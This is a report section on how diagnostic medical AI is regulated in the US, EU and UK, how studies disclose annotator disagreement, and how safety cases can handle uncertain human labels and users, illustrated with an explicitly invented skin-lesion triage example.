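| European Union | Medical-device rules; duty to support AI literacy | AI Act rules on data, oversight and accuracy | Advice on combining the two laws | Removing devices from those AI Act rules |
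| United Kingdom | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | – | Principles for machine learning in devices | National Commission's recommendations |

### United States

American law treats diagnostic software as a medical device unless it meets four criteria that Congress set in 2016. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, lists the first as a requirement that the software not analyse medical images. A system that analyses mammograms is therefore a device, however closely a radiologist checks its results.

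Software that works only from a written history can be exempt from the device rules. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets the criteria. According to the National Law Review, the FDA will now apply this condition by considering how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is, which affects how much a doctor has time to review. The guidance also discusses software that recommends a single option because no other is clinically appropriate, but it doesn't explain how the FDA will judge whether that is the case. Doctors who disagree about a diagnosis may also disagree about whether there is only one appropriate option.

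A federal regulation requires evidence that software that marks suspicious areas on radiology images improves readers' performance when they use it as instructed. The labelling must describe the intended users and their training. The performance test measures the average across readers, so a system could pass it while making some readers perform worse. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, AI predictions had this effect on radiologists who were confident that a finding was absent.

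The FDA's guidance on reader studies for such software, last revised in 2022, gives more specific advice on annotators. It calls the clinicians who set the reference standard "truthers" and recommends that developers report their number, qualifications and instructions, and what clinical information they had. Developers should also explain how they combined the truthers' answers and dealt with inconsistencies. Truthers should not take part in the study as readers, so that a panel is not tested against its own opinion.

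A January 2025 FDA draft extends this advice to AI-enabled devices in general. *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices* (Al-Faruque, 2025) describes the 67-page draft, which covers a product's whole life. The FDA asks developers to describe the uncertainty in their reference standard and their plan for equivocal cases. If clinicians set the standard, developers should also assess how much those clinicians vary from one another and from their own earlier answers. A developer who followed this advice would have to disclose most of the uncertainty and disagreement that a majority vote hides.

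The FDA has not finalised the draft, however, and has put the final version on the "B-list" of its planned guidance, which is for documents it will publish if it has the resources. Even the final version would not be law. Knobbe Martens, another law firm, quotes the FDA's standard statement that guidance documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities". Developers may still follow the guidance, because the FDA's reviewers can ask for the same information before they clear a device.

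### European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) sets the rules for medical devices. Most diagnostic software needs approval from an independent assessor called a notified body. Manufacturers must reduce the risk of use error as far as possible, taking into account users' knowledge, experience and training. They must also make diagnostic devices accurate enough for their purpose and state the limits of that accuracy.

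The regulation has no specific rule on how clinicians should label training data, and it only partly covers mistakes made by users who are unsure. Its definition of an incident includes use error caused by a device's ergonomic features, so it can cover a dermatologist who accepts a wrong answer because the display is confusing. If the display was clear and she was simply unsure, it is much less obvious that anyone has to report her mistake.

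The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI devices that need a notified body's approval. Article 10 requires suitable practices for annotation and labelling, and data sets that are "to the best extent possible, free of errors". This standard is easier to apply to a wrong click in a menu than to a lesion on which dermatologists split seven to three, because nobody may know which of the ten votes are errors. The same article requires developers to set out what they assume their data measure. This is more useful for uncertain judgements, because a developer would have to state whether "benign" means that the patient had no cancer or that most dermatologists thought so.

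Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an answer. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Under Article 15, developers must declare the system's accuracy, and the measure they used, in the instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people. The article doesn't specify a reference standard, so a developer could declare 100% accuracy for the system in the earlier rash example, which matched a large panel every time but was right about only 84 of 100 patients.

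### When the European rules start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements and took effect on 27 July 2026. It sets two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act
- 2 August 2028 for products that are high-risk under the product laws in Annex I, including the medical-device rules

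Most diagnostic AI therefore falls under the later date, as Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) confirms. But Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, some of which are also medical devices. Under the Omnibus, these devices follow the assessment procedure in the device rules, but both dates seem to apply to them. A cautious developer would prepare for the earlier date.

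Many systems will be exempt even after August 2028. A developer that has lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A skin-cancer classifier trained on majority votes could stay in use for years before Article 10 applied to it. However, systems intended for public authorities, which may include those for public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030.

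The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applies to hospitals. Under Article 4 of the AI Act, they had to ensure that staff who use AI understood it well enough. They now have to "take measures to support" that understanding, but don't have to guarantee how well any individual understands AI.

Two further changes could alter the rules for medical devices before 2028. The first, already law, requires the European Commission to specify by 2 August 2027 where product laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act, and lets it limit the Act's requirements in those areas, including Articles 10, 14 and 15. The device regulation covers accuracy and use error, but it doesn't mention labelling or automation bias, so it would be harder to argue that it gives equivalent protection there.

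The second change is only a proposal, which the Commission made in December 2025. It would move the medical device rules from Section A to Section B of Annex I. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to AI medical devices, though the Commission could adopt specific rules for them later. The Omnibus moved the machinery rules to Section B but left the medical device rules in Section A. Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, a statement from the notified bodies' association, says the Act's requirements therefore still apply directly to devices. Notified bodies will check compliance with the Act and the device rules in the same assessment.

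The European Parliament is expected to vote on its position on the proposal in early 2027, according to a progress report by the Council of the European Union (2026). Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that Parliament's health committee supports removing requirements that appear in both laws and wants the Commission to write rules tailored to AI devices. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. If the reform passes before August 2028, Articles 10, 14 and 15 may never apply directly to most diagnostic AI, and what replaces them would depend on rules that have not been written yet.

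### United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 still apply to diagnostic AI. They are based on European directives from the 1990s and contain no specific rules on training labels or automation bias. Since June 2025, stricter rules have required manufacturers to monitor their devices in use. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) states in *Regulation of AI in healthcare* that it is still considering what the rules for AI as a medical device should be.

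In 2021 the MHRA, the FDA and Canada's regulator published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. Two of the principles are that developers should understand the limitations of their reference standard and should focus on how well the clinician and the AI perform together. The principles don't set a minimum number of annotators or an acceptable level of disagreement.

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory group, has proposed broader changes. It received 761 responses to a call for evidence, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People who answer such calls are not a representative sample, but they include many who would have to follow the rules.

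The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*, they include continuous monitoring of AI devices, public access to safety information and stronger powers to protect patients. HTN also describes a proposal for staged authorisation, in which hospitals that are ready for AI would use a system under extra controls while its developer gathers evidence for full approval. This could show how clinicians handle doubtful cases before a system is widely used, provided the hospitals record the clinicians' doubts. The recommendations are not binding, and according to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the government will respond separately on how to take them forward.

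### What researchers should disclose

Reporting guidelines are checklists for writing scientific papers. STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, and TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers prediction models. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for early, small-scale use in clinics, and CONSORT-AI (2020) is for randomised trials. The table gives the items most relevant to human judgement.

| Guideline | About annotators | About users |
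|---|---|---|
| STARD-AI | How they set the reference standard, whether they knew the test result, and what happened to unclear results | Whether people reading the test knew the reference answer |
| TRIPOD+AI | Their qualifications and demographic characteristics, if the outcome needs subjective interpretation | Whether they must handle the input data, and what expertise they need |
| DECIDE-AI | – | Who they were, how they were trained, and when and why they departed from the AI's advice |
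| CONSORT-AI | – | What expertise they needed, how they handled input data, and how the AI's output contributed to decisions |

A paper can satisfy these items without reporting that annotators disagreed. For example, it could satisfy TRIPOD+AI's item on annotators by stating that two dermatologists with ten years' experience had labelled the images, without mentioning that they disagreed on a third of them. CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, does cover how much annotators varied and how the researchers resolved discrepancies. But neither checklist specifically covers whether annotators could record their own doubt.

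DECIDE-AI comes closest to measuring reliance. It asks authors to report when users changed their minds because of the AI. CONSORT-AI also asks for any analysis of the AI's errors, which could show whether clinicians caught them.

### How often they disclose it

Audits suggest that many papers leave out this kind of detail. Plana and colleagues (2022) reviewed 41 randomised trials of machine-learning tools in healthcare and found that none met every CONSORT-AI item. Thirty-eight had no description of how poor-quality or missing input data were assessed, and 38 had no analysis of the AI's errors.

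Martindale and colleagues (2024) found much better reporting in 65 trials, which covered a median of 90% of CONSORT-AI items. Both results can be true, because a paper can report nearly every item and still omit the error analysis. Only three of the 52 journals that published these trials explicitly endorsed or required the checklist, so authors often had little outside pressure to follow it.

Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) examined both labelling and reporting in dermatology studies. Of 56 studies that developed new algorithms for skin cancer, only 36 met the accepted standard for labelling the disease. In the other 20, high accuracy did not necessarily mean that the algorithm had found cancers.

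Public summaries of devices on the American market are also incomplete. Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) reviewed the summaries of 692 AI devices and found detailed performance results for 46.1% of them. Only 1.9% linked to a scientific publication on safety and effectiveness. The FDA may have seen more than it published, so these figures measure only what a hospital can find out.

These audits focused on study design, patients and results. Their headline findings don't include how often summaries report the number of annotators or how much they disagreed. An auditor could collect both figures from the same documents, and they would help a hospital compare two products.

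### When the overseer is unsure

Suppose the AI Act already applied to a service like DERM's, in which a consultant dermatologist reviews each recommendation to discharge. The software gives one lesion a 97% probability of being benign. The consultant, looking at the same photograph, thinks melanoma is unlikely but can't rule it out. Because she is trained, knows about automation bias and has the authority to overrule the software, the hospital has met the Act's main requirements for human oversight, whatever she decides.

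If a clinician accepts the software's answer that a lesion is benign and it proves to be a melanoma, an investigator may call it automation bias. If she overrules the software and the lesion is harmless, she may have trusted it too little, a risk that Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't name. The article lets her overrule the software but doesn't specify how much doubt justifies doing so. It also doesn't require the software to let her record her doubt, or the hospital to give her somewhere to send the case. American law leaves a similar gap for software that works from written histories. Its test is whether a clinician can review the basis for a recommendation, not whether that review would settle the diagnosis.

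The AI Act does have a rule for doubtful cases when software identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera footage. Two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, so if either is unsure, nobody acts. This protects innocent people from arrest, but the same rule could be dangerous in medicine. If two dermatologists had to confirm a melanoma before a surgeon could remove it, patients with disputed melanomas would not get surgery. It would make more sense to require two people to agree that a lesion is harmless before leaving it in place.

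Lawmakers have a reason to leave such rules to doctors: the threshold for a biopsy differs between diseases, so a single figure in the AI Act would be wrong for many patients. Professional standards and negligence law also apply to a doctor who is unsure. But a doctor can handle her own doubts according to good practice and still not know how much the software's 97% should reduce them, especially if the software was trained on dermatologists' judgements of the same kind of photograph.

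Developers could answer part of this question under the Act's existing wording. Article 14 requires oversight measures that fit the risk, which the developer can build into the system or specify for the hospital to carry out. For the skin-cancer service, the instructions could require a second opinion or a biopsy whenever the reviewer can't rule out melanoma. The Act doesn't explicitly require such an instruction, but a notified body could reasonably ask why it was missing.

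## How can developers and hospitals show that a system is safe when human input is uncertain?

A developer could answer a notified body's questions with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. If human judgement is uncertain, the case needs tests that the system could fail because its annotators or users were unsure. Before testing, the developer should set the pass marks and decide what to do if the system misses them. The two published medical assurance cases described below examine a model's performance in detail but contain little evidence about how clinicians would use it when they are unsure.

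### Claim, argument, evidence and doubt

Suppose a developer claims that a skin-cancer tool misses no more melanomas than a hospital's dermatologists do. The evidence is a test in which the tool missed 10 of 200 melanomas and the dermatologists missed 14. The argument that the test supports the claim is that the photographs came from the hospital's own cameras, pathologists had confirmed every melanoma, and the dermatologists had the same information as in their daily work. The remaining doubt is anything that could still make the claim false. For example, only three of the patients may have had dark skin, and the gap of four melanomas could be due to chance.

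A safety case sets out claims about a system's safety and the evidence for them. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries from carmaking to healthcare have since adopted them. Developers are supposed to keep the case up to date while the system is in use. For diagnostic AI, a new camera or a new group of users can undermine a claim even if the software stays the same.

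Some engineers write each doubt into a safety argument as a "defeater", a reason why a claim might be false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) does this for a hypothetical claim that an AI system poses no risk of harm from new kinds of cyberattack. According to the paper, the argument is incomplete while defeaters remain unanswered.

### AMLAS and ISO 14971

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for building a safety case while developing a machine-learning model. Uncertain labels or users can matter in all six stages of the method.

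| AMLAS stage | What the developer does | Where uncertain labels or users matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out which of the whole system's safety requirements the model must meet | How far clinicians check the output, and whether they may defer to it |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns these into measurable targets | How well experts do the same task |
| 3. Data | Collects, labels and checks the cases | How annotators reach a label, and how the developer records it |
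| 4. Learning | Trains models and chooses one | Whether to train on every answer or only the majority's |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on cases its developers have never seen | Whether the test answers are themselves reliable |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the model in its setting and monitors it | Wrong or doubtful entries by users |

Hawkins and colleagues cite the retinopathy study by Krause and colleagues to show that labels matter. They report that the same model made 30% fewer errors when the researchers replaced the specialists' majority vote with labels the specialists had agreed through discussion. An error rate of 10%, for example, would fall to 7%. A pass mark for errors therefore means little unless the developer also fixes in advance how annotators will produce the test labels.

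AMLAS is weaker on doubt that discussion can't remove. It requires developers to check that labels match the "ground truth", and one method it suggests is having at least three people agree on each label. That catches slips but not shared mistakes, and it would hide doubt about an ambiguous photograph. Stage 6 does require developers to plan for erroneous inputs. A clinician's tentative correction could count as one, although AMLAS's examples are mostly about sensors and cameras.

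AMLAS also does not specify how much risk is acceptable. Medical device manufacturers decide this under ISO 14971, an international standard. They identify hazards, estimate the risk from each based on the probability and severity of harm, reduce it where necessary, judge the overall risk that remains, and keep monitoring the device in use.

ISO's *Medical devices* (2026) explains how to apply this standard to machine learning. Its final draft advises manufacturers to include people on the risk team who know how users may misinterpret an output. It adds that the team's knowledge can include what the data mean in clinical practice. Someone with that knowledge could check what a label such as "benign" records. The draft also recommends setting the device's acceptance criteria at the start of development, so that test results don't influence them.

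ISO published the guidance in June 2026. It doesn't cover large language models, so the developer of a diagnostic chatbot has to apply the general standard without this guidance. According to BSI's *Consultation on new guidelines for the application of ISO 14971*, an earlier guide from the British and American standards bodies included over-trust among the challenges of AI safety.

### Published cases for retinal disease and sepsis

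*Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning* (Picardi and Habli, 2019) presents an assurance case for a system that other researchers had tested at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The system uses one neural network to turn a three-dimensional scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and another to diagnose disease from the map and recommend one of four levels of referral.

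The case treats clear and ambiguous parts of a scan separately. For clear parts, the claim is that the network's map matches one drawn by hand. For ambiguous parts, the developers trained several copies of the network, and the claim is that these can produce different but plausible maps. The only evidence for the second claim is a set of videos of the alternative maps. The videos show that the copies differ where the image is poor, but they can't establish that any of the maps is correct or that a clinician would use them safely. Picardi and Habli also include a claim that clinicians can interpret the maps, but they mark it as still "to be developed".

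The evidence for the referral recommendations is better. The reference standard for 997 test scans came from clinical records, which included each patient's final diagnosis. Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same scans. The network matched the two best specialists and outperformed the other six experts. When the experts could also see photographs of the retina and clinical notes, the network matched the best five and outperformed the other three.

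The case also covers another 993 scans, which the developers used for validation. Three junior graders labelled them, and a senior grader settled disagreements. A reviewer can therefore question whether one senior grader was enough, but the case doesn't state how often the juniors disagreed. All the data came from one hospital. The experts also worked without the system, so the results can't show how well a clinician performs with it. Picardi and Habli acknowledge that their case does not directly address patient safety.

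Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis rather than diagnosing it, in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They started from possible harms and defined four hazards, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure. Doctors disagree about how low is dangerous, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a range of cut-offs. For three hazards, the AI made significantly fewer unsafe recommendations than clinicians had made, and for the fourth it made about as many.

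Festor and colleagues then retrained the model with a penalty for unsafe recommendations. Clinicians had made 21,489 unsafe decisions at 984,269 decision points (2.2%), and the retrained model made 18,929 (1.9%), or 12% fewer. These figures come from the records used for training, so they show that the model learned the rules but not that it would follow them with new patients. Some clinicians may also have had good reasons, missing from the records, for decisions that were counted as unsafe.

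Using several cut-offs is a good way to handle a disputed definition because readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the definition chosen. But neither case tests what happens when an unsure clinician works with the AI. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* likewise finds that AMLAS and an assurance pattern by Picardi and colleagues don't fully cover how clinicians and AI interact.

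### An invented skin-lesion triage tool

This example and its figures are invented. A hospital receives photographs of 10,000 suspicious lesions a year, of which 200 are melanomas. A triage tool estimates the probability of melanoma from each photograph and from findings that a nurse can enter or correct, such as bleeding or recent growth. It then recommends discharge, refers the patient to a skin clinic, or sends the photograph to a dermatologist. It may recommend discharge only if its estimate is below 5%, the threshold for excision in the earlier example.

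The overall claim is that missed melanomas and needless excisions will do no more harm with the tool than they do now. Four hazards could make this false.

| Hazard | Claim | Pass mark, set before testing | Evidence | If the tool fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous training labels | The tool rarely clears a melanoma that divided dermatologists | At most 4 melanomas among 200 disputed lesions that it would discharge | Ten dermatologists' separate answers, and tissue from all 200 lesions | Send all disputed types of lesion to the clinic; retrain on every answer |
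| Inflated test results | The tool finds more than 90% of melanomas | At most 12 missed out of 200; on cases without tissue results, no worse than current readers at any plausible annotator reliability | Separate results for tissue, follow-up and panel opinion | Delay release and test a new version on new cases |
| Unsure corrections during use | A doubtful or wrong entry does not lead to the discharge of a melanoma | No referral of a melanoma changes to discharge; correct entries fix at least half of the tool's errors | Stored cases with altered entries, and a study of the hospital's own staff | Require a second clinician before an entry can lower the risk |
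| Handover without benefit | Dermatologists do enough better to justify their time | Harm falls by more than 0.1 units per reading | Decisions by the tool and by dermatologists on the same past cases | Examine these patients in person |

**Ambiguous labels.** A lesion counts as disputed if at least two of ten dermatologists call it malignant. To allow for chance, a tool passes if it wrongly clears at most four melanomas in 200 disputed lesions. A tool with a true error rate of 5% of these lesions would pass about 3% of the time, and one with a rate of 1% would pass 95% of the time. At 2%, a tool would fail more than a third of the time, so a developer who expects that rate should collect more lesions. The test leaves out melanomas that fewer than two dermatologists recognise, and the developer should record that as a remaining doubt.

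Test results can overstate a tool's accuracy. A tool that misses 12 of 200 melanomas has found 94% of them, but allowing for chance, the test shows only that it finds more than 90%. For lesions without tissue results, the developer can calculate uncertainty-adjusted accuracy at several reliability settings that the hospital chooses beforehand. If the tool fails, the developer needs new cases for the next test, because adjusting the tool until it passes on the old cases would show only that it works on those.

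Suppose the tool refers 190 of the 200 melanomas. To test the effect of unsure corrections, the developer takes each stored case, changes one finding at a time to 40%, 60% or the wrong answer, and checks whether any referral becomes a discharge. If one kind of change never has this effect in 190 cases, the true rate at which it turns referrals into discharges is probably below 1.6%. A tool that ignored every entry would also pass this test, so correct entries must fix at least half of the tool's errors. The developer then has nurses and dermatologists from the hospital use the tool, with extra melanoma cases in which it wrongly recommends discharge. They must find at least as many of these melanomas as similar staff find without the tool.

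**Handover.** The last pass mark uses the earlier weights of 19 for a missed melanoma and 1 for a false alarm. In 1,000 past cases that the tool would hand over, the tool itself would have missed 6 melanomas and raised 300 false alarms, a loss of 6 × 19 + 300 = 414. Dermatologists looking at the same photographs missed 8 and raised 200 false alarms, a loss of 8 × 19 + 200 = 352. Handing over these cases therefore reduces the loss by 0.062 units per reading, which is below the pass mark.

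In-person examination would have missed 2 melanomas and raised 150 false alarms, for a loss of 188. That is a gain of 0.226 per patient, so examining patients in person is worthwhile even if each appointment adds 0.2 units of loss. The comparison with photographs is less certain, because dermatologists would have passed if they had missed five melanomas instead of eight. The hospital needs more cases before it rules out handover using photographs.

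A tool could pass all four tests and still be unsafe. It might perform worse on dark skin, or the photographs at another clinic might be too blurred. The hospital would need to address these risks in separate claims and name a person to decide whether each remaining doubt is acceptable.

### Which practices have evidence behind them?

The invented case relies on six practices. Researchers have tested parts of each, but the studies described so far don't show that any of these practices reduces the number of missed cancers.

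| Practice | What the evidence supports | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every annotator's answer | Models trained on all the answers reflect annotators' doubts better than models trained on majority labels | That patients benefit |
| Record annotators' expertise and doubt | Both can help to predict accuracy, often only slightly | That a fuller record makes a tool safer |
| Report results across plausible annotator reliabilities | On Google's skin data, this exposed doubt that a single score hid | That hospitals then choose better tools |
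| Stress-test with tentative and wrong entries | Such entries lowered accuracy in several experiments | That fixing these faults improves care |
| Study representative users | An AI that outperformed most radiologists did not improve their average accuracy | That a small study can predict how a whole hospital will respond |
| Monitor overrides and outcomes | Hospitals using DERM learned that none of 734 patients whose discharge they had overturned had skin cancer | That monitoring detects a failing tool in time |

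The evidence is probably strongest for studying representative users, because the experiments on reliance involved clinicians and found effects that a test of the AI alone would have missed. The evidence on tentative corrections is weaker but still justifies a stress test, which a developer can run on stored cases without risk to patients.

For each label, a developer could record a code number for the annotator, their specialty and experience, the date, the version of the instructions, and the clinical information they had. The annotator would also state whether the photograph was good enough and how likely the most dangerous diagnosis was. If one dermatologist turned out to have misread the instructions, the developer could find and replace that person's labels. If the developer had kept only the majority vote, someone would have to label the whole collection again.

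Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe similar principles for clinical trials in *AI-driven quality enhancement of medical datasets*. Every record must be attributable to a person and made at the time of the event it describes. In *MS-DKC*, Khan, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) propose a "knowledge card" for collections of outlined medical images. The card covers the quality of the annotations and the developer's confidence in each entry. They use the cards to help choose and adapt models, which does not show whether recorded doubt makes a diagnosis safer.

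### When monitoring hides missed cancers

Verification bias also affects monitoring, because a hospital usually learns the outcome only for patients the tool flagged. This can make a worsening tool appear to improve. Suppose the hospital replaces its cameras at the end of the invented tool's first year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions flagged | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Melanomas among them | 190 | 160 |
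| Lesions cleared | 8,000 | 8,500 |
| Melanomas among them (unknown to the hospital) | 10 | 40 |

The hospital sees false alarms fall from 1,810 to 1,340, while the share of flagged lesions that prove to be melanoma rises from 9.5% to 10.7%. But the tool now finds 80% of melanomas instead of 95%, so it misses four times as many. The hospital also sees 30 fewer melanoma diagnoses, but a difference of that size could be due to chance.

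Examining a random sample of cleared patients removes the bias, but the sample must be large. If dermatologists examined 500 of the 8,500 people cleared in year 2, they would expect to find two or three melanomas, with about a one in ten chance of finding none. The hospital could instead examine more of the patients who scored just below the threshold, where missed melanomas are probably more common, and a smaller random sample of the rest. It would then have to weight the results, as in the earlier biopsy example. A cancer registry would cover everyone, but the results would take longer to arrive.

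The best early warning in this example is the fall in the share of lesions flagged, from 20% to 15%, which can be detected without knowing patients' outcomes. The fall is far larger than chance would produce in 10,000 patients a year. Hawkins and colleagues recommend checking whether a system's inputs still resemble its training data, which could have revealed the effect of the new cameras sooner. AMLAS doesn't explain how to find errors when nobody learns the outcome.

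Counts of overrides have a similar gap. A dermatologist who overturns the tool's recommendation to discharge a patient sends that patient to the clinic and can learn the result, but one who wrongly accepts the recommendation may never find out. The hospitals using DERM, for example, learned of cancers among accepted discharges mainly if patients came back. A falling override rate could also mean that the tool has improved or that reviewers have stopped looking carefully. To find out which, a hospital could sometimes add old cases with a wrong recommendation to the queue, tell reviewers in advance that it will do this, and measure how many they catch.

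If the developer retrains the tool only on biopsy results from flagged patients, the training set will contain few examples of the melanomas it misses, and the tool may keep missing them. The developer should add cases from random checks and the cancer registry, and record how the hospital selected them.

### Paperwork, confidence and cost

Critics of safety cases worry that developers will produce documents to satisfy a regulator without making anything safer. Building a safety case does take a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* builds one for a car's pedestrian braking system and reports that AMLAS results in 34 items of evidence.

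*Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes a reply from the Health Foundation, a British charity, that writing a safety case "helps expose existing implicit assumptions and risk acceptance judgements". The retinal case supports this to some extent, because its diagram shows that one claim about ambiguous scans rests on videos. But neither Picardi and Habli nor Festor and colleagues tested whether their safety case led to safer decisions. *Improving safety claims in digital health interventions* warns that poorly defined evidence leads to false conclusions, and a long safety case can still contain a lot of poorly defined evidence.

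A case is more likely to affect decisions if someone other than the developer can stop the release when the tool misses a pass mark. That person needs enough expertise to question the evidence. Picardi and Habli mention an "imbalance of skills" between the developers of new technologies and the people who assess them. Hiring an outside statistician or dermatologist could reduce this imbalance. A small developer could also save effort by writing the four claims first and collecting only evidence that could change a decision about them.

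Another objection is that numbers for confidence in an argument are arbitrary. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident in each of the four claims about the triage tool. If the claims fail independently, confidence in all four is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. But the claims may share a weakness, such as relying on pathologists who all misread the same kind of melanoma. Depending on how the failures overlap, the combined figure could be anywhere from 80% to 95%. And if the 95% was a guess, the combined figure is also a guess, even though the calculation makes it look precise.

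This objection applies to an overall confidence score but not to measured results. "Four melanomas in 200 lesions" is a count, and statisticians can calculate how much chance might have affected it. Nobody has a comparable way to measure the probability that the developer overlooked an important hazard. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* identifies a specific gap in its cyberattack example, where the argument considers only financial harm. A reviewer of the triage tool can do more with "only three melanomas were on dark skin" than with "90% confident", because the first statement shows which cases to collect next.

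Cost is a stronger objection. Tian and colleagues write, without giving a source, that the industry commonly estimates the cost of annotating a large medical dataset at the million-dollar level. The extra cost of recording doubt depends on how much of the dataset needs it. Suppose three dermatologists already label each of 20,000 training photographs for the invented tool, and their time costs £100 an hour.

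| Extra work | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all three answers | Almost none | Almost nothing |
| Add a probability of melanoma to every reading | 107 hours | £10,700 |
| Add seven more readers for every training photograph | 1,167 hours | £117,000 |
| Add seven more readers for 800 test photographs | 47 hours | £4,700 |

These figures assume that each added probability takes 6.4 seconds, as Collins and colleagues estimated for crowdworkers, and that each new reading takes 30 seconds. If dermatologists needed five minutes per reading, the last option would take 467 hours and cost about £47,000. The developer could use that option for 500 test photographs on which the first three readers disagreed or suspected melanoma, and 300 chosen at random from the rest. The random group is necessary because three readers will often agree on a lesion even when a group of ten would disagree.

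Following up patients could cost more than annotation. If a clinic appointment costs £150, examining 500 cleared patients would cost £75,000 a year and might still miss the decline in the example. Hospitals that use the same tool could combine the results of their random checks. If ten hospitals had the same decline and each examined 500 patients, they would expect to find about 24 melanomas in total, compared with about six before the decline, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.
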